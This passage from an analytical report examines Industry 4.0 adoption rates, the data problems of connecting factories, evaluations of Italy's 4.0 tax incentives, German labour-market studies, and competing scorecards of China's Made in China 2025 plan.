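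A year earlier, Bitkom (2025) had reported that 71 percent of companies were using Industry 4.0 applications. The increase is much more likely to come from a change in Bitkom's question or list of applications than from real adoption, which would mean that nine out of ten companies that had gone without for over a decade started within a year, during an industrial slump. Digital marketplaces were among the most common applications in 2025, and a company can use one without connecting any machines. In the 2025 survey, 49 percent of companies considered Germany more of a laggard than a leader.

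Bitkom's survey also leaves out companies with fewer than 100 employees, which make up most German manufacturers. The research institutes IAB and ZEW sampled more systematically in 2016. They drew about 2,000 establishments at random from official records, grouped by size, industry and region, so they could weight the answers to represent the whole country. About half used what the researchers classed as 4.0 technologies. That figure covers offices and shops as well as factories, and adoption was higher among service companies than among manufacturers.

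### One technology, many adoption rates

Survey results on AI in German industry can vary widely depending on how AI use is defined. GTAI cites a study by the network equipment maker Cisco in which 65 percent of German industrial companies used AI in their ongoing processes. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 40 percent used it for intelligent control and planning. Fjodorovs and Dieterle give 42 percent for AI in production, citing Bitkom's 2025 survey and one by the consultancy Capgemini. But MHP (2024) reported AI in manufacturing processes at only 20 percent of companies in the German-speaking region. AI spread quickly in these years, so some of the gap between 20 and 40 percent may be real growth. The gap between 65 and 40 percent is more likely to come from the wording, because a company's "processes" include office work such as accounting.

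None of these figures shows how many companies depend on AI, meaning that production would stop or suffer badly without it. A hypothetical industry of 10 large companies with 2,000 employees each and 90 small ones with 100 each can illustrate how this stricter definition and company size affect the results.

| Definition of adoption | Large adopters | Small adopters | Share of companies | Share of employees |
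|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI anywhere | 9 | 45 | 54% | 78% |
| Uses AI in production | 6 | 18 | 24% | 48% |
| Depends on AI in production | 2 | 2 | 4% | 14% |

Companies with 78 percent of the industry's employees use AI, but only 4 percent of companies depend on it, so an industry association and a sceptic can both cite accurate figures. Weighting by employees is better for judging the effect on the economy, because large companies produce more than small ones. But it counts everyone at a company with 2,000 employees, even if the company only uses AI to inspect welds on one line with 50 workers.

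The growth forecasts of 2014 and 2015 depended on adoption in the strictest sense. For an industry's value added to rise 30 percent, the technology would have to run much of its production, and a single application in a company would not be enough. Bitkom's figure of 97 percent therefore does not support its earlier growth forecast. If the figure did measure serious use, the missing productivity gains would be harder to explain.

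### Why connecting a factory takes so long

Many companies have stayed at stage two because reaching stage three is mostly a data problem, which a new machine does not solve. Fjodorovs and Dieterle illustrate this with the route of a single part through a company's software:

1. A designer draws the part in a design program. The planning software needs the drawing as a parts list, so that buyers can order material.
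2. The quality software needs the dimensions and surface requirements to plan inspections.
3. A manufacturing program turns the drawing into instructions for the machine, with an order of operations and a time for each.
4. The planning software needs those operations and times for its work plan.
5. The production control software has to send the right instructions to the right machine at the right moment.

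If the designer later widens a hole by a millimetre, all these systems have to be updated. They often come from different suppliers and hold their own versions of the same part, so someone has to define what counts as "the part" in each system and when each version takes effect. Connecting two systems does not help if their definitions or versions don't match.

Most German factories contain equipment of different ages and makes, which adds to the difficulty. Common standards exist, such as OPC UA for exchanging machine data and the Asset Administration Shell for describing a machine digitally, but engineers still often have to define and build the interfaces separately for each project. This weakens the hope in the ministry's 2015 study that agreeing on a standard would make connection cheap. However, the robot maker Kuka has connected machining equipment, some of it 30 years old, so factories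 do not always have to wait for new machines, as Kagermann and colleagues had suggested.

Even a well-connected factory can run on bad data. Fjodorovs and Dieterle report that many companies' master data no longer match reality. Master data are the basic records of parts, machines and standard working times that all the other software relies on. If the records allow twelve minutes for a job that workers have learned to do in eight, an experienced foreman will plan for eight, but scheduling software will leave the machine idle for a third of the time it has reserved. Workers also still enter many production figures by hand, sometimes in an office at the end of the shift, which causes errors and makes real-time control impossible.

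Companies pay to clean up their data long before they see a return. The return on consistent part numbers is also much harder to calculate than the return on a sensor that prevents a known fault. In a 2025 survey by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which Fjodorovs and Dieterle cite, 43 percent of companies named investment among their main challenges with digitalisation.

Small companies find adopting the technology hardest. *Towards the Next Decade of Industrie 4.0* (2022), a review by researchers at acatech, found that small companies had poorer data management than large ones and dropped digital projects first when money ran short. Those that supply a much larger customer may also have to adopt whatever system that customer chooses. Some small companies with healthy finances saw no reason to start at all, which the review calls a "laziness–success paradox". Fjodorovs and Dieterle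 describe a similar pattern among Germany's specialised world-market leaders, whose products sold well in the early years of Industry 4.0 and which dealt with problems by hiring more people. Now that business is worse, these companies have a stronger reason to change but find it harder to carry out a long and expensive reorganisation.

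## Studies that compare firms and workers with and without the technology or the subsidy

Germany's employment totals cannot show whether Industry 4.0 added factory jobs, as BCG forecast, or reduced them, as the IAB and BIBB forecast, because the totals also reflect energy prices, the pandemic and everything else that happened in those years. Data on individual companies make it easier to separate these influences. Economists compare companies that bought the technology or claimed a subsidy for it with companies that did not, and use the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first otherwise.

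A method called difference-in-differences compares how much each of the two groups changed. Comparing them at a single moment would be misleading, because companies that buy advanced machines tend to be larger and better run to start with. The figures below come from an evaluation of an Italian tax break for Industry 4.0 machines.

| Number of employees (2016 = 100) | End of 2016 | March 2019 | Change |
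|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that used the tax break in 2017 | 100 | 111.3 | +11.3 |
| Similar companies that did not | 100 | 104.4 | +4.4 |

The similar companies grew by 4.4 percent without the tax break, so the estimated effect is the additional growth of the companies that received it, about 7 percentage points. Measuring each group's growth from its own starting point removes lasting differences between the groups, such as better management, while subtracting one group's growth from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as Italy's economic recovery.

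The result is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the tax break, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before the tax break, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. Suppose a company wins a large export order in 2017, buys a machine to fill it and hires ten people. A researcher using this method would attribute all ten jobs to the machine, although the order led to both the purchase and the hiring.

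### Italy's tax break of 2017

Italy offers the clearest test of a policy labelled "Industry 4.0". Its 2017 national plan introduced "hyper-depreciation", which let companies deduct an extra 150 percent of a qualifying machine's price from their taxable profits. On a machine costing €100,000, that saved €36,000 in tax over several years. To qualify, a company had to connect the machine to its own IT system.

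The government expected the measure to cover about €10 billion of investment. Bratta, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Digitalization Policies*, used tax returns to measure what companies had actually claimed and linked them to records of hirings and departures. Romano (2020), in *Crescono gli occupati grazie agli investimenti agevolati in tecnologie 4.0*, reported €3.8 billion for 2017, claimed by about 8,000 companies. Machine-tool makers were taking more than six months to deliver, so many orders arrived too late to count that year. Adding them raises the total to about €7 billion, which still leaves the government's forecast some 40 percent too high. (The estimate omits partnerships and sole traders, so the real gap was a little smaller.)

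The researchers estimated the effect on jobs, the 7 percentage points in the table, by matching each group of beneficiaries with companies that had looked similar in 2016. The difference came from extra hiring, since departures hardly changed. Hiring rose most at large companies and, among occupations, for skilled manual workers and machine operators. These results don't fit the fear that networked machines would cause large job losses in factories, at least within two years.

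The main weakness is that companies chose whether to invest, and matching them on size, sector and region does not account for whether a company had just won an order. The timing is somewhat suspicious because 2.6 of the 7 points had appeared by the end of 2017, when many of the machines had only just arrived. Companies may have hired people to run the machines, but companies that were already expanding would show the same pattern. The comparison also measures the effect of investing with the tax break, which is larger than the effect of the tax break itself because some companies would have bought the machines anyway.

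Romano argued that a considerable share of the beneficiaries would not have invested without the tax break, on the grounds that 84.7 percent had never invested in 4.0 technologies before. But that figure covers every company that had not invested in at least two of six technologies, so it would include one that had already bought smart robots and nothing else. Romano works for Confindustria, the employers' federation, which produced the study with the finance ministry. Both had an interest in a good result, because Confindustria's members could claim the tax break and the ministry had to justify it.

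### Italy's tax credit from 2020 to 2023

The Italian government replaced hyper-depreciation with a tax credit in 2020. *Transition 4.0 Plan* (2026), a much larger evaluation by the Bank of Italy and the Ministry of Economy and Finance, covers about €22 billion of credits on €60 billion of machinery. It uses tax, employment and company accounts data from 2016 to 2023.

The paper improved on simple matching by weighting every company outside the scheme so that the weighted group's investment moved in step with the beneficiaries' investment before 2020. This "synthetic" comparison group ensures parallel trends before 2020 only for investment. For jobs and productivity, the paper tested separately whether the trends had been parallel and discarded results where they had not.

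They estimated effects separately by company size, measured by revenue, and by the year a company first claimed the credit. In the table, the investment rate is a year's investment as a percentage of the company's total assets. Labour productivity is revenue per employee, and total factor productivity is also based on revenue.

| Company size | Investment rate (percentage points) | Employment growth (percentage points) | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
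|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | +3.5 to +4.0 | +3 to +5 | About +6.5% (2020 starters) and +3.6% (2021 starters) | No gain found |
| Small | +1.5 to +1.7 | +2 to +3, in two of four starting years | About +4.7% (2020 starters) | About +2.2% (2020 starters) |
| Medium | +0.7 | Slightly less than small companies, in two of four starting years | About +3.1% (2020 starters) | No gain found |
| Large | +0.4 | No gain found | Negative for 2021 starters | Negative for 2021 starters |

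Companies had been investing about 5 percent of their assets a year, so the smallest ones increased their investment by more than two thirds. Micro companies that started in 2020 were still investing 2.9 percentage points more in their fourth year, which suggests they weren't just buying early what they would have bought later anyway. Allowing for each company's sector, age, size and earlier productivity hardly changed the estimate.

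Each euro of tax credit produced about €1.50 of additional investment across all beneficiaries. Companies spent €60.2 billion and received €21.8 billion, or €2.76 of spending per euro of credit, so by this estimate a little over half of the subsidised spending was additional. The estimate for large first-time users, €4.60 of extra investment per euro, is harder to accept because large companies as a whole bought only about €3.20 of eligible machinery per euro. The study suggests that large companies also put up buildings and bought supporting equipment. Another possibility is that these companies were expanding for other reasons and the comparison did not account for this.

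The productivity results matter most because the plan was meant to raise productivity. More machinery per worker should raise revenue per worker, and it did at some smaller companies. But only one group, the small companies that started in 2020, became noticeably better at turning machinery and labour into revenue. This result is more convincing than a favourable one would have been, because official evaluators had little reason to hide an official programme's success.

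The paper's explanation is that companies bought machines without investing enough in skills and reorganisation. Around 80 percent of the credits went on equipment, and the scheme's credits for separate software came to only €414 million. Yet the paper also found no productivity gain among companies with more skilled workers or among those that had made other digital investments. This counts against the explanation, unless those measures are too crude to identify companies that really changed how they work.

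The scheme's conditions suggest a related reason. A machine qualified if it could be identified and exchange data with the company's systems, which is roughly connectivity, the second of acatech's six stages. Companies did not have to use the data. The state was therefore paying for the step that most German companies said they had already taken by 2020, while the difficult work of cleaning up data and acting on it came afterwards.

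The gains may also need more time. The gains the authors did find were mostly among companies that started in 2020 and had used their machines longest, as the productivity J-curve predicts. But the main analysis excludes companies that had used the 2017 tax break, and when the authors added these more experienced companies, they still found no effect on productivity. They were wary of relying on the J-curve without supporting evidence. Some other evaluations of Italian 4.0 incentives have found higher labour productivity at subsidised companies, with large differences by size and sector. Those results do not necessarily conflict with the absence of a wider efficiency gain, because extra machinery alone can raise labour productivity.

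Both official evaluations found that employment grew, but they differ on where. The study of 2017 found the largest hiring effect at large companies, while the later one found no employment effect there. Large companies that first claimed support after 2020 were latecomers, which may explain some of the difference. The earlier study also found more hiring of young people. The later one found almost no change in the age mix, and the exception coincided with an increase in an existing subsidy for hiring young people. Mariani (2024), who included the plan's training incentives, called the results "a little more complex and controversial" than the earlier finding of new jobs without displacement.

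Each job created through the credit cost between €109,000 and €270,000. Italy's support for Industry 4.0 had results like those of an ordinary subsidy for machinery. Economists have estimated similar costs for an older Italian programme of investment grants, under a 1992 law, which also raised investment and employment without raising productivity. Studies of investment incentives in the United States and Britain have found much the same.

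### Workers at German companies that adopted early

Germany had no comparable tax break, so researchers there compared companies by the technology they used. In *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Arntz, Genz and colleagues (2024) linked a 2016 establishment survey by IAB and ZEW to the social security records of the 318,000 people who worked at the 2,032 establishments between 2011 and 2016. They sorted the establishments into three groups: those that had not invested, those that had invested mainly in established digital technology such as computers and robots, and "frontier" adopters, which had invested mainly in AI, augmented reality, smart factories or cloud computing.

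The share of routine jobs fell across the German workforce in those five years, and it fell fastest among frontier adopters as a group. This does not show that smart factories were replacing routine workers, because in a breakdown of the change, the average frontier adopter had slightly increased its share of routine workers, though not by a statistically significant amount.

This happened because large and small adopters behaved differently and some adopters grew faster than others. Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect of growth. Both have 100 employees, with 80 doing routine work at one and 20 at the other, so half of all the jobs are routine. The less routine company then grows to 150 people with the same mix, while the other does not change. Now 110 of the 250 jobs are routine, or 44 percent, although nobody has lost a job to a machine. Arntz and colleagues found this pattern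 among frontier adopters, and also found that the larger ones did replace routine work.

In their job forecasts, the IAB and BIBB researchers had assumed that occupations with much routine work would shrink as factories went digital. These occupations did shrink among early adopters, but not in most of the companies concerned. A forecast that applied the average trend to every factory would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

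The study cannot establish that the technology caused the changes, because it only shows how much of the total change each group of companies accounts for. The companies with fewer routine jobs might have grown faster even without AI or cloud computing. The managers also had to recall in 2016 what technology they had used in 2011. The group of frontier adopters is broad and can include both a smart factory and an office that moved its files to the cloud.

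ZEW's *Technological Transformation Causes Divide in German Labour Market* forecast that companies' investment in digital technology would raise employment by 1.8 percent between 2016 and 2021. That is about 560,000 jobs when applied to the roughly 31 million employees then covered by German social security. The researchers calculated the figure by feeding companies' investment plans into an economic model, not by counting jobs created. *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2019) describes such results as scenarios for the next five years.

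BCG expected extra jobs to come from higher sales, whereas ZEW expected companies to need more people to introduce the technology, without more demand for their products. More staff for the same sales means lower productivity, at least at first. If ZEW was right, this extra hiring may partly explain the disappointing productivity figures, and some of the jobs might disappear once the systems are running.

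### Robots and the German regions

The best-known German evidence on automation concerns industrial robots. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) compared local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. It predicted each region's exposure to robots from the region's mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed nationally. Comparing regions by the robots they had actually installed would have been misleading, because a booming region buys robots and hires people at the same time.

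Suppose carmakers across the country install 60 robots for every 1,000 workers, and other industries install none. A region where 30 percent of workers are in car plants then has a predicted exposure of 18 robots per 1,000 workers, and a region where the share is 5 percent has an exposure of 3. If the first region loses more factory jobs than the second, after allowing for other differences between them, the researchers attribute the extra loss to robots.

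*German Robots*, an earlier version of *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. Total employment did not fall, because service companies hired more people. The 2021 paper found the same pattern. Existing factory workers were, if anything, more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job at the same plant. Those who lost out were mainly young people entering the labour market, whom the factories would otherwise have hired.

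This result is close to what IAB and BIBB forecast for Industry 4.0, with fewer jobs in factories, more in services and little change overall. The result gives their scenario some historical support but does not test it, because the data end in 2014, three years after the launch in Hannover, and include industrial robots whether or not they exchange data with anything. Most of these robots belong to what the programme's founders called the third industrial revolution. Regions with many car plants also differ from other regions in ways besides their use of robots, so a slump in car exports could look like an effect of automation if the researchers did not fully account for it.

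### Listed companies under Made in China 2025

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared Chinese listed companies that the plan targeted with other listed companies. The targeted companies raised their spending on research and development relative to their size. In their summary, Branstetter and Li reported little statistical evidence that productivity improved. According to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, there was no clear increase in patents.

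Before the plan began, the targeted companies were already more productive than other companies and received more subsidies. Comparing the two groups only after 2015 would therefore have made the plan look successful even if it had achieved nothing.

Under the plan, targeted companies received more subsidies for innovation than the comparison group, but not more subsidies in total. The study therefore tests a shift towards innovation subsidies, and its weak results do not show what a large increase in total support would have done. Companies could also have relabelled some existing spending as research to qualify, which would raise their reported research spending without producing any inventions.

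The comparison leaves out companies that are not on the stock market, including Huawei. It also misses any gains that reached the comparison group. If a targeted chipmaker's better chips help an untargeted appliance maker, the difference between them shrinks even though both have gained. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of a plan meant to build up whole supply chains. There is little other research to settle the matter, and Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, call the systematic study of China's industrial policy "still in its infancy".

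### How adopters can grow while the economy stagnates

Italian beneficiaries hired more workers and bought more machines, but Italy's real GDP was only 1.9 percent higher in 2025 than in 2007, according to Istat's *Ruolo della conoscenza nell'evoluzione del sistema economico* (2026). The increase was nearly 20 percent in France, Germany and Spain. Most of that gap is unrelated to Industry 4.0, and the plan started only in 2017. Still, someone who read only the company studies would expect stronger national growth.

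Stronger companies adopt first. About 15 percent of Italian companies that used the 2017 tax break had already reached a medium-high or high level of digital maturity, compared with 9 percent of all companies. German adopters employed a larger share of skilled workers than non-adopters, and the companies China targeted were more productive from the start. Such companies often grow faster with or without new machines. If a comparison doesn't fully adjust for that advantage, some of the growth attributed to the technology would have been in the national total anyway.

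Adopters can also take customers from other companies. In an industry with 1,000 jobs, 200 of them at companies that adopt a technology, the adopters might win orders from their competitors and add 16 jobs while the competitors cut 16. Employment would rise by 8 percent at the adopters and fall by 2 percent at the competitors, so difference-in-differences would give an effect of 10 percentage points, even though the industry still had 1,000 jobs. The estimate would exceed the adopters' own growth because the method assumes that, without the technology, they would also have lost 2 percent of their jobs.

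Subsidised companies can take work from unsubsidised ones. This can distort the Italian job figures, since many of the two groups compete in the same towns and trades. The distortion is smaller for exporters, whose new customers may come from foreign competitors. Moving work to better companies also raises average productivity, even if no company improves. Soldani, writing for the OECD, found that jobs in Italy had been moving from smaller to larger companies, but that the many small, unproductive ones still held down the national average. Giunta and Mantuano (2025) described a widening gap between a few highly digital companies and a large number that used only basic technology.

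The remaining reason is that the effect was small relative to national employment. Few Italian companies claimed the machinery credit, no more than 6.3 percent in any one year, but they were larger than average and in 2022 employed 26 percent of all employees. The evaluation estimated an employment gain of 0.7 to 3.4 percent at beneficiaries over four years. For a quarter of the workforce, that comes to 0.2 to 0.9 percent of national employment, less than the swings the pandemic caused. The net gain would be smaller still if other companies lost jobs to the beneficiaries.

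The scale was even smaller in Germany, where ZEW reported that 4.0 technologies made up on average only 5 percent of production equipment and 8 percent of office equipment in 2016, although about half of establishments used them. If that 5 percent of production equipment had raised its output by the full 30 percent that the Fraunhofer study expected in machinery, and the other machines had produced as much as before, total output would have risen by 1.5 percent.

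## China's numerical targets and the scorecards of Made in China 2025

China set more numerical targets than Germany or the EU did. Made in China 2025 set national targets for 2020 and 2025, and a separate roadmap added more than 250 for individual industries. Since 2024, a newspaper, a US congressional commission, two business lobbies, a German research institute and a Chinese state academy have assessed the results. By one assessment China reached over 86 percent of its goals, and by another it broadly succeeded in half of the sectors. Most of the scoring concerns Chinese companies' market shares. The plan's targets for factories are closer to Industry 4.0, but evaluators have paid them less attention.

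### The plan's targets for factories

The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) lists twelve national indicators and sets separate goals for pilot smart factories. The table shows those most directly related to production.

| Target | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of manufacturing output per worker | – | about 7.5% a year from 2016 | about 6.5% a year from 2021 |
| Research spending as a share of manufacturers' revenue | 0.95% | 1.26% | 1.68% |
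| Companies using digital design tools | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Key processes under numerical control | 33% | 50% | 64% |
| Energy per unit of industrial value added, compared with 2015 | – | −18% | −34% |
| Operating costs, production time and defect rate in pilot factories (each) | – | −30% | −50% |

Compounded over ten years, the productivity target means that output per worker almost doubles.

The targets for design tools and for numerical control, in which a computer guides a machine's movements, measure only computerisation, the first of acatech's six stages, so China could have met both without having any smart factories.

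The pilot factories are a better test, because the technology was supposed to lower costs and reduce defects. But the plan gave no starting year for the cuts, and it directed the pilots to regions and companies that already had good basic conditions, so their results would not be typical.

### How the factory targets turned out

The fullest Chinese accounts appeared in early 2026 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body. *我国智能制造发展十年回顾总结与未来展望* (苏, 李 and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year review of smart manufacturing, reports more than 35,000 basic smart factories, 8,000 advanced and 500 excellent ones, plus 15 candidates for a top tier. *从制造大国到制造强国* (朱, 延 and colleagues, 2026), a study of China's progress from a large to a strong manufacturing country, gives figures for research, productivity and energy.

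| Target for 2025 | Nearest outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending of 1.68% of revenue | 1.82% in 2024 | Met early |
| Output per worker up 6.5% a year | Up 7% a year in current dollars, 2012–2024 | Possibly met |
| Defect rate in pilots down 50% | Down 45.4% in the 500 excellent factories | Close, in a favourable sample |
| Production time in pilots down 50% | Development time down 29% in the same factories | Not comparable |
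| Operating costs in pilots down 50% | No figure in the ten-year review | Unknown |
| Energy per unit of value added down 34% | Down about 9% in manufacturing, 2012–2024 | Doubtful |

The research target is the clearest success. 朱 and colleagues give a figure of 0.85 percent for 2012, just below the plan's 0.88 percent for 2013, so the two series probably measure the same thing. Part of the rise may come from slower growth in revenue, the ratio's denominator. American and German manufacturers spend more than 3 percent of revenue on research.

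The 45.4 percent fall in defects is an average for the best 1 percent or so of China's smart factories. Officials ranked these factories as excellent partly because they performed well, so their average is little guide to the other 99 percent. Development time is the time it takes to design a new product and get it ready for production, while the target concerned the time it takes to make one. A company can halve its development time with better design software without making its products any faster.

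朱 and colleagues report that manufacturers produced $6.89 of value added per kilogram of oil equivalent in 2024, up from $6.30 in 2012, in constant prices. Energy use per dollar of value added therefore fell by about 9 percent, while the plan's target was a 34 percent fall. The comparison is not exact, because the target also covers mining and utilities and starts in 2015, but the two measures would have to differ greatly to explain the gap.

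### Productivity and employment

Output per manufacturing worker rose from $19,400 in 2012 to $43,800 in 2024, according to 朱 and colleagues. That is growth of 7 percent a year, about the same as the plan's target. However, these figures are in current dollars, so they also reflect inflation and exchange rates, while the target was presumably for real growth.

Economy-wide figures give some reason for doubt. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, a research group at the University of Cambridge, cites a projection that Chinese output per worker would grow by only about 4.5 percent in 2025. Boullenois and colleagues found that total factor productivity growth had stagnated over the decade. Productivity could still have grown faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. Industrial value added grew by 5.9 percent in 2025, according to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.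 At that rate, industrial output per worker would grow by 6.5 percent if the workforce shrank by about half a percent.

The workforce has almost certainly shrunk by more than that. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) puts manufacturing output at $3.2 trillion in 2015 and $4.6 trillion in 2024. Dividing the 2024 figure by $43,800 per worker gives about 105 million workers. If productivity grew steadily from 2012, the 2015 workforce would have been about 135 million. China would then have lost about 30 million manufacturing jobs in nine years, four times the German manufacturing workforce.

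This estimate is rough because it combines two sources and assumes steady growth. The direction of the change in employment is more certain than its size, because employment could have stayed level only if output per worker had already reached about $30,500 in 2015, a rise of 57 percent in three years.

In Germany, a fall in employment on this scale would have counted as the programme's worst failure. The Chinese plan set no employment target among its national indicators, and 苏 and colleagues present smart manufacturing partly as a remedy for a labour shortage. They write that factories in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong could not find enough staff in 2012 and began replacing people with machines. The totals do not show how many workers lost their jobs to machines and how many retired or moved to better service jobs.

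### The roadmap's market shares

The sector roadmap, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) put online that autumn, set different targets, including Chinese robot makers' share of the Chinese market, the share of components from domestic suppliers, and the year in which China would deliver its first large airliner. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) reports that 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and senior representatives contributed to the roadmap. The government calls it non-binding, although a vice premier publicly endorsed it.

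Made in China 2025 did much better on the use of robots than on Chinese brands' share of robot sales. Chinese factories installed three times as many industrial robots in 2024 as in 2015, and China now has 41 percent of all those in use worldwide. But Chinese brands had only about half of the home market in 2024, against a roadmap target of 70 percent for 2025, so the scorecards list robots as a shortfall. Germany's programme also aimed both to sell the equipment and to use it.

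The plan itself included one self-sufficiency goal, which was for China to supply 40 percent of its core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. 陈, 干 and colleagues (2026) concluded in *工业强基*, a review of the programme for industrial foundations, that the weakness in these foundations had only begun to ease and that China still did not fully control its supply of core components, key materials and industrial software. 朱 and colleagues add that China's share of global value added in these basic industries was 7.4 percent in 2024, lower than in 2012.

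### Who scored the plan, and how

In April 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources and checked each one. The Hong Kong newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, presented the result in its headline as proof that American tariffs and sanctions had not worked. Such a count gives every goal the same weight, so a magnetic resonance scanner with a stronger magnet than planned counts as much as the most advanced chip-making equipment, which China lacks.

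Blaugher and colleagues work for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine what trade with China means for American security. They looked at global market share, domestic sourcing and whether China could make certain products at all. China met most of its key goals in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicine and medical devices, ships, and space equipment. The commission's task gives its staff a reason to emphasise Chinese strength, and they stressed progress even in sectors where China had missed its targets.

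Boullenois and colleagues mostly set the targets aside and asked four questions: whether China depended less on imports, whether it depended less on foreign companies, whether its companies could compete worldwide, and whether they led in technology. The first two questions have different answers in some industries, because when a foreign company moves a production line to China, imports fall but China still relies on a foreign company. They judged that China had largely succeeded in reducing its dependence on imports. They found that Chinese companies had made rapid progress in technology but had not reached parity in many sectors, and 62 percent of the foreign companies they surveyed expected Chinese rivals to catch up within five to ten years. Some of this evidence comes from members of the US Chamber of Commerce, who compete with the companies they were asked about.

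In *Made in China 2025*, written for MERICS, Mischer (2025) rated railway equipment, electric vehicles and green energy as successes and five other sectors as moderate successes. The weakest of the ten were aerospace and the combined sector of machine tools and robots. MERICS is a Berlin institute that a German foundation set up and China sanctioned in 2021. *Made in China 2025: The Cost of Technological Leadership*, from the European Chamber of Commerce in China, credited China with leadership or near-leadership in a wide range of the plan's industries. The chamber's members compete with Chinese manufacturers.

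The Chinese Academy of Engineering then evaluated its own roadmap. In *中国制造业十大重点领域突破发展成效评估* (王, 尤 and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of the plan's ten key areas, 26 academy members and more than 500 industry experts assessed 16 industries on market position, technology and security of supply. They found that five had exceeded expectations, two had fully met them, eight had "basically" met them and one had failed.

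Even the most generous official evaluator failed one of the 16 industries, operating systems and industrial software. China still relies on foreign companies for the advanced three-dimensional design, simulation and machining software that networked factories run on. This industry may matter the most of the 16 to Industry 4.0.

The evaluators disagree more about what counts as meeting a target than about the data. Mischer put Chinese companies' share of the home market for industrial robots in 2024 at 48 percent, Blaugher and colleagues at 52 percent, and 王 and colleagues at almost 60 percent. All three figures are below the 70 percent target. The first two recorded a miss, while 王 and colleagues placed robots among the industries that had basically completed their tasks.

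The roadmap called for one or two Chinese companies among the world's top five robot makers. Blaugher and colleagues marked this target as achieved because the Chinese appliance maker Midea had bought Germany's Kuka in 2016, though the planners may not have had an acquisition in mind. The largest home-grown Chinese robot makers each have less than 2 percent of the world market by value.

### Electric cars and airliners on each scorecard

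| Evaluator | Electric vehicles | Large aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | Ahead of competitors on technology as well as price | Long-haul airliner among the unmet goals, but almost all aerospace goals met |
| Blaugher and colleagues | Most key goals met | All seven aviation goals missed |
| Boullenois and colleagues | Competitive worldwide, with overcapacity at home | Still highly dependent on foreign companies |
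| Mischer | A success, with a price war | Limited success; relies heavily on foreign suppliers |
| 王 and colleagues | Expectations exceeded; world-leading | Tasks basically completed |

Evaluators agree that electric car sales grew so much that the choice of evaluation method doesn't matter, and they differ only on whether to subtract anything for side effects. Chinese sales of new-energy vehicles, which include plug-in hybrids, rose from 330,000 in 2015 to 12.9 million in 2024, almost 65 percent of the world total, according to 王 and colleagues. The People's Daily reports 16.5 million for 2025. Domestic makers had 90 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2024 and bought most of their parts locally, apart from advanced chips.

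The verdict on aircraft depends on how the sector is defined. The plan grouped aviation with space, so the newspaper's count included a Mars landing, a space station and the BeiDou navigation satellites, which outnumbered the one unmet goal, an airliner. Blaugher and colleagues separated the two and gave space a pass and aviation a fail. Mischer discussed aerospace mainly through the C919, a narrow-body jet from state-owned COMAC. The academy also separated aviation from space, but it counted drones, in which China is strong, as part of aviation.

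The evaluators also judged the same facts by different standards. The roadmap called for deliveries of a 150-seat jet by 2020 and a 10 percent share of the domestic market by 2025. COMAC delivered its first C919 in 2023 and only 13 in 2024, enough for about 7 percent of domestic demand. Blaugher and colleagues consider both targets missed, while 王 and colleagues consider the C919 a major breakthrough because China had no such aircraft in service before.

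The American evaluators correctly marked the CJ-1000A, China's jet engine for the C919, as a miss because the roadmap's target was to have it on the market by 2025 and it was still in trials. The Chinese evaluators did not score the engine against that target, but accurately cited its development as a sign that China was gradually freeing itself from foreign technology.

### A chip forecast that became a target

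The roadmap set explicit market-share goals for other sectors but not for semiconductors. For chips it gave a baseline scenario that projected the size of the industry and its market, and Blaugher and colleagues treated those projections as goals. By that measure, semiconductors look like the plan's biggest miss, since Chinese producers were supposed to supply half of the domestic market by 2020 and supplied 16.6 percent. Blaugher and colleagues cite the analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey, who thought the projection rested on "highly questionable assumptions".

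The 50 percent figure was therefore a forecast that readers later treated as a target, much as Bitkom's estimate of potential came to be read as a forecast. It was wrong either way, but a missed forecast suggests that the people who drew it up misjudged where the industry stood, rather than that the policy was weak.

China's share of world capacity for older types of logic chip, which go into cars and household appliances, rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. 王 and colleagues count chips among the industries that basically completed their tasks, and stress that chip output quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. They concede that foreign companies still dominate high-end chips.

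### The official verdict and its index

The plan's first overall goal was for China to join the ranks of the world's manufacturing powers by 2025. 朱 and colleagues declared this goal achieved, based on an index of 18 indicators with weights set by experts. China scored 128.85 points in 2024, overtaking Japan at 128.77. A lead of 0.08 points is too small to be meaningful in an index of this kind, and 朱 and colleagues note that the weak yen had held down parts of Japan's score. China's gain on Japan is real, however, since the gap was 32 points in 2012.

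The State Council complained in 2015 that Chinese manufacturing was "large but not strong". China's score on the academy's index of manufacturing strength rose by 36.5 points between 2012 and 2024, and half of that, 18.2 points, came from the component for size. The component for quality and efficiency contributed 7.7 points, and China's gap to the United States on it narrowed only from 40.2 points to 38.9.

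Government statements have been more upbeat. At a press conference in January 2026, deputy industry minister Zhang Yunming said Chinese permanent magnets, batteries and perovskite materials had reached an advanced international level, according to China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026). In the South China Morning Post's count, however, new materials had the lowest completion rate of any sector, at 75 percent.

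### Subsidies, overcapacity and price wars

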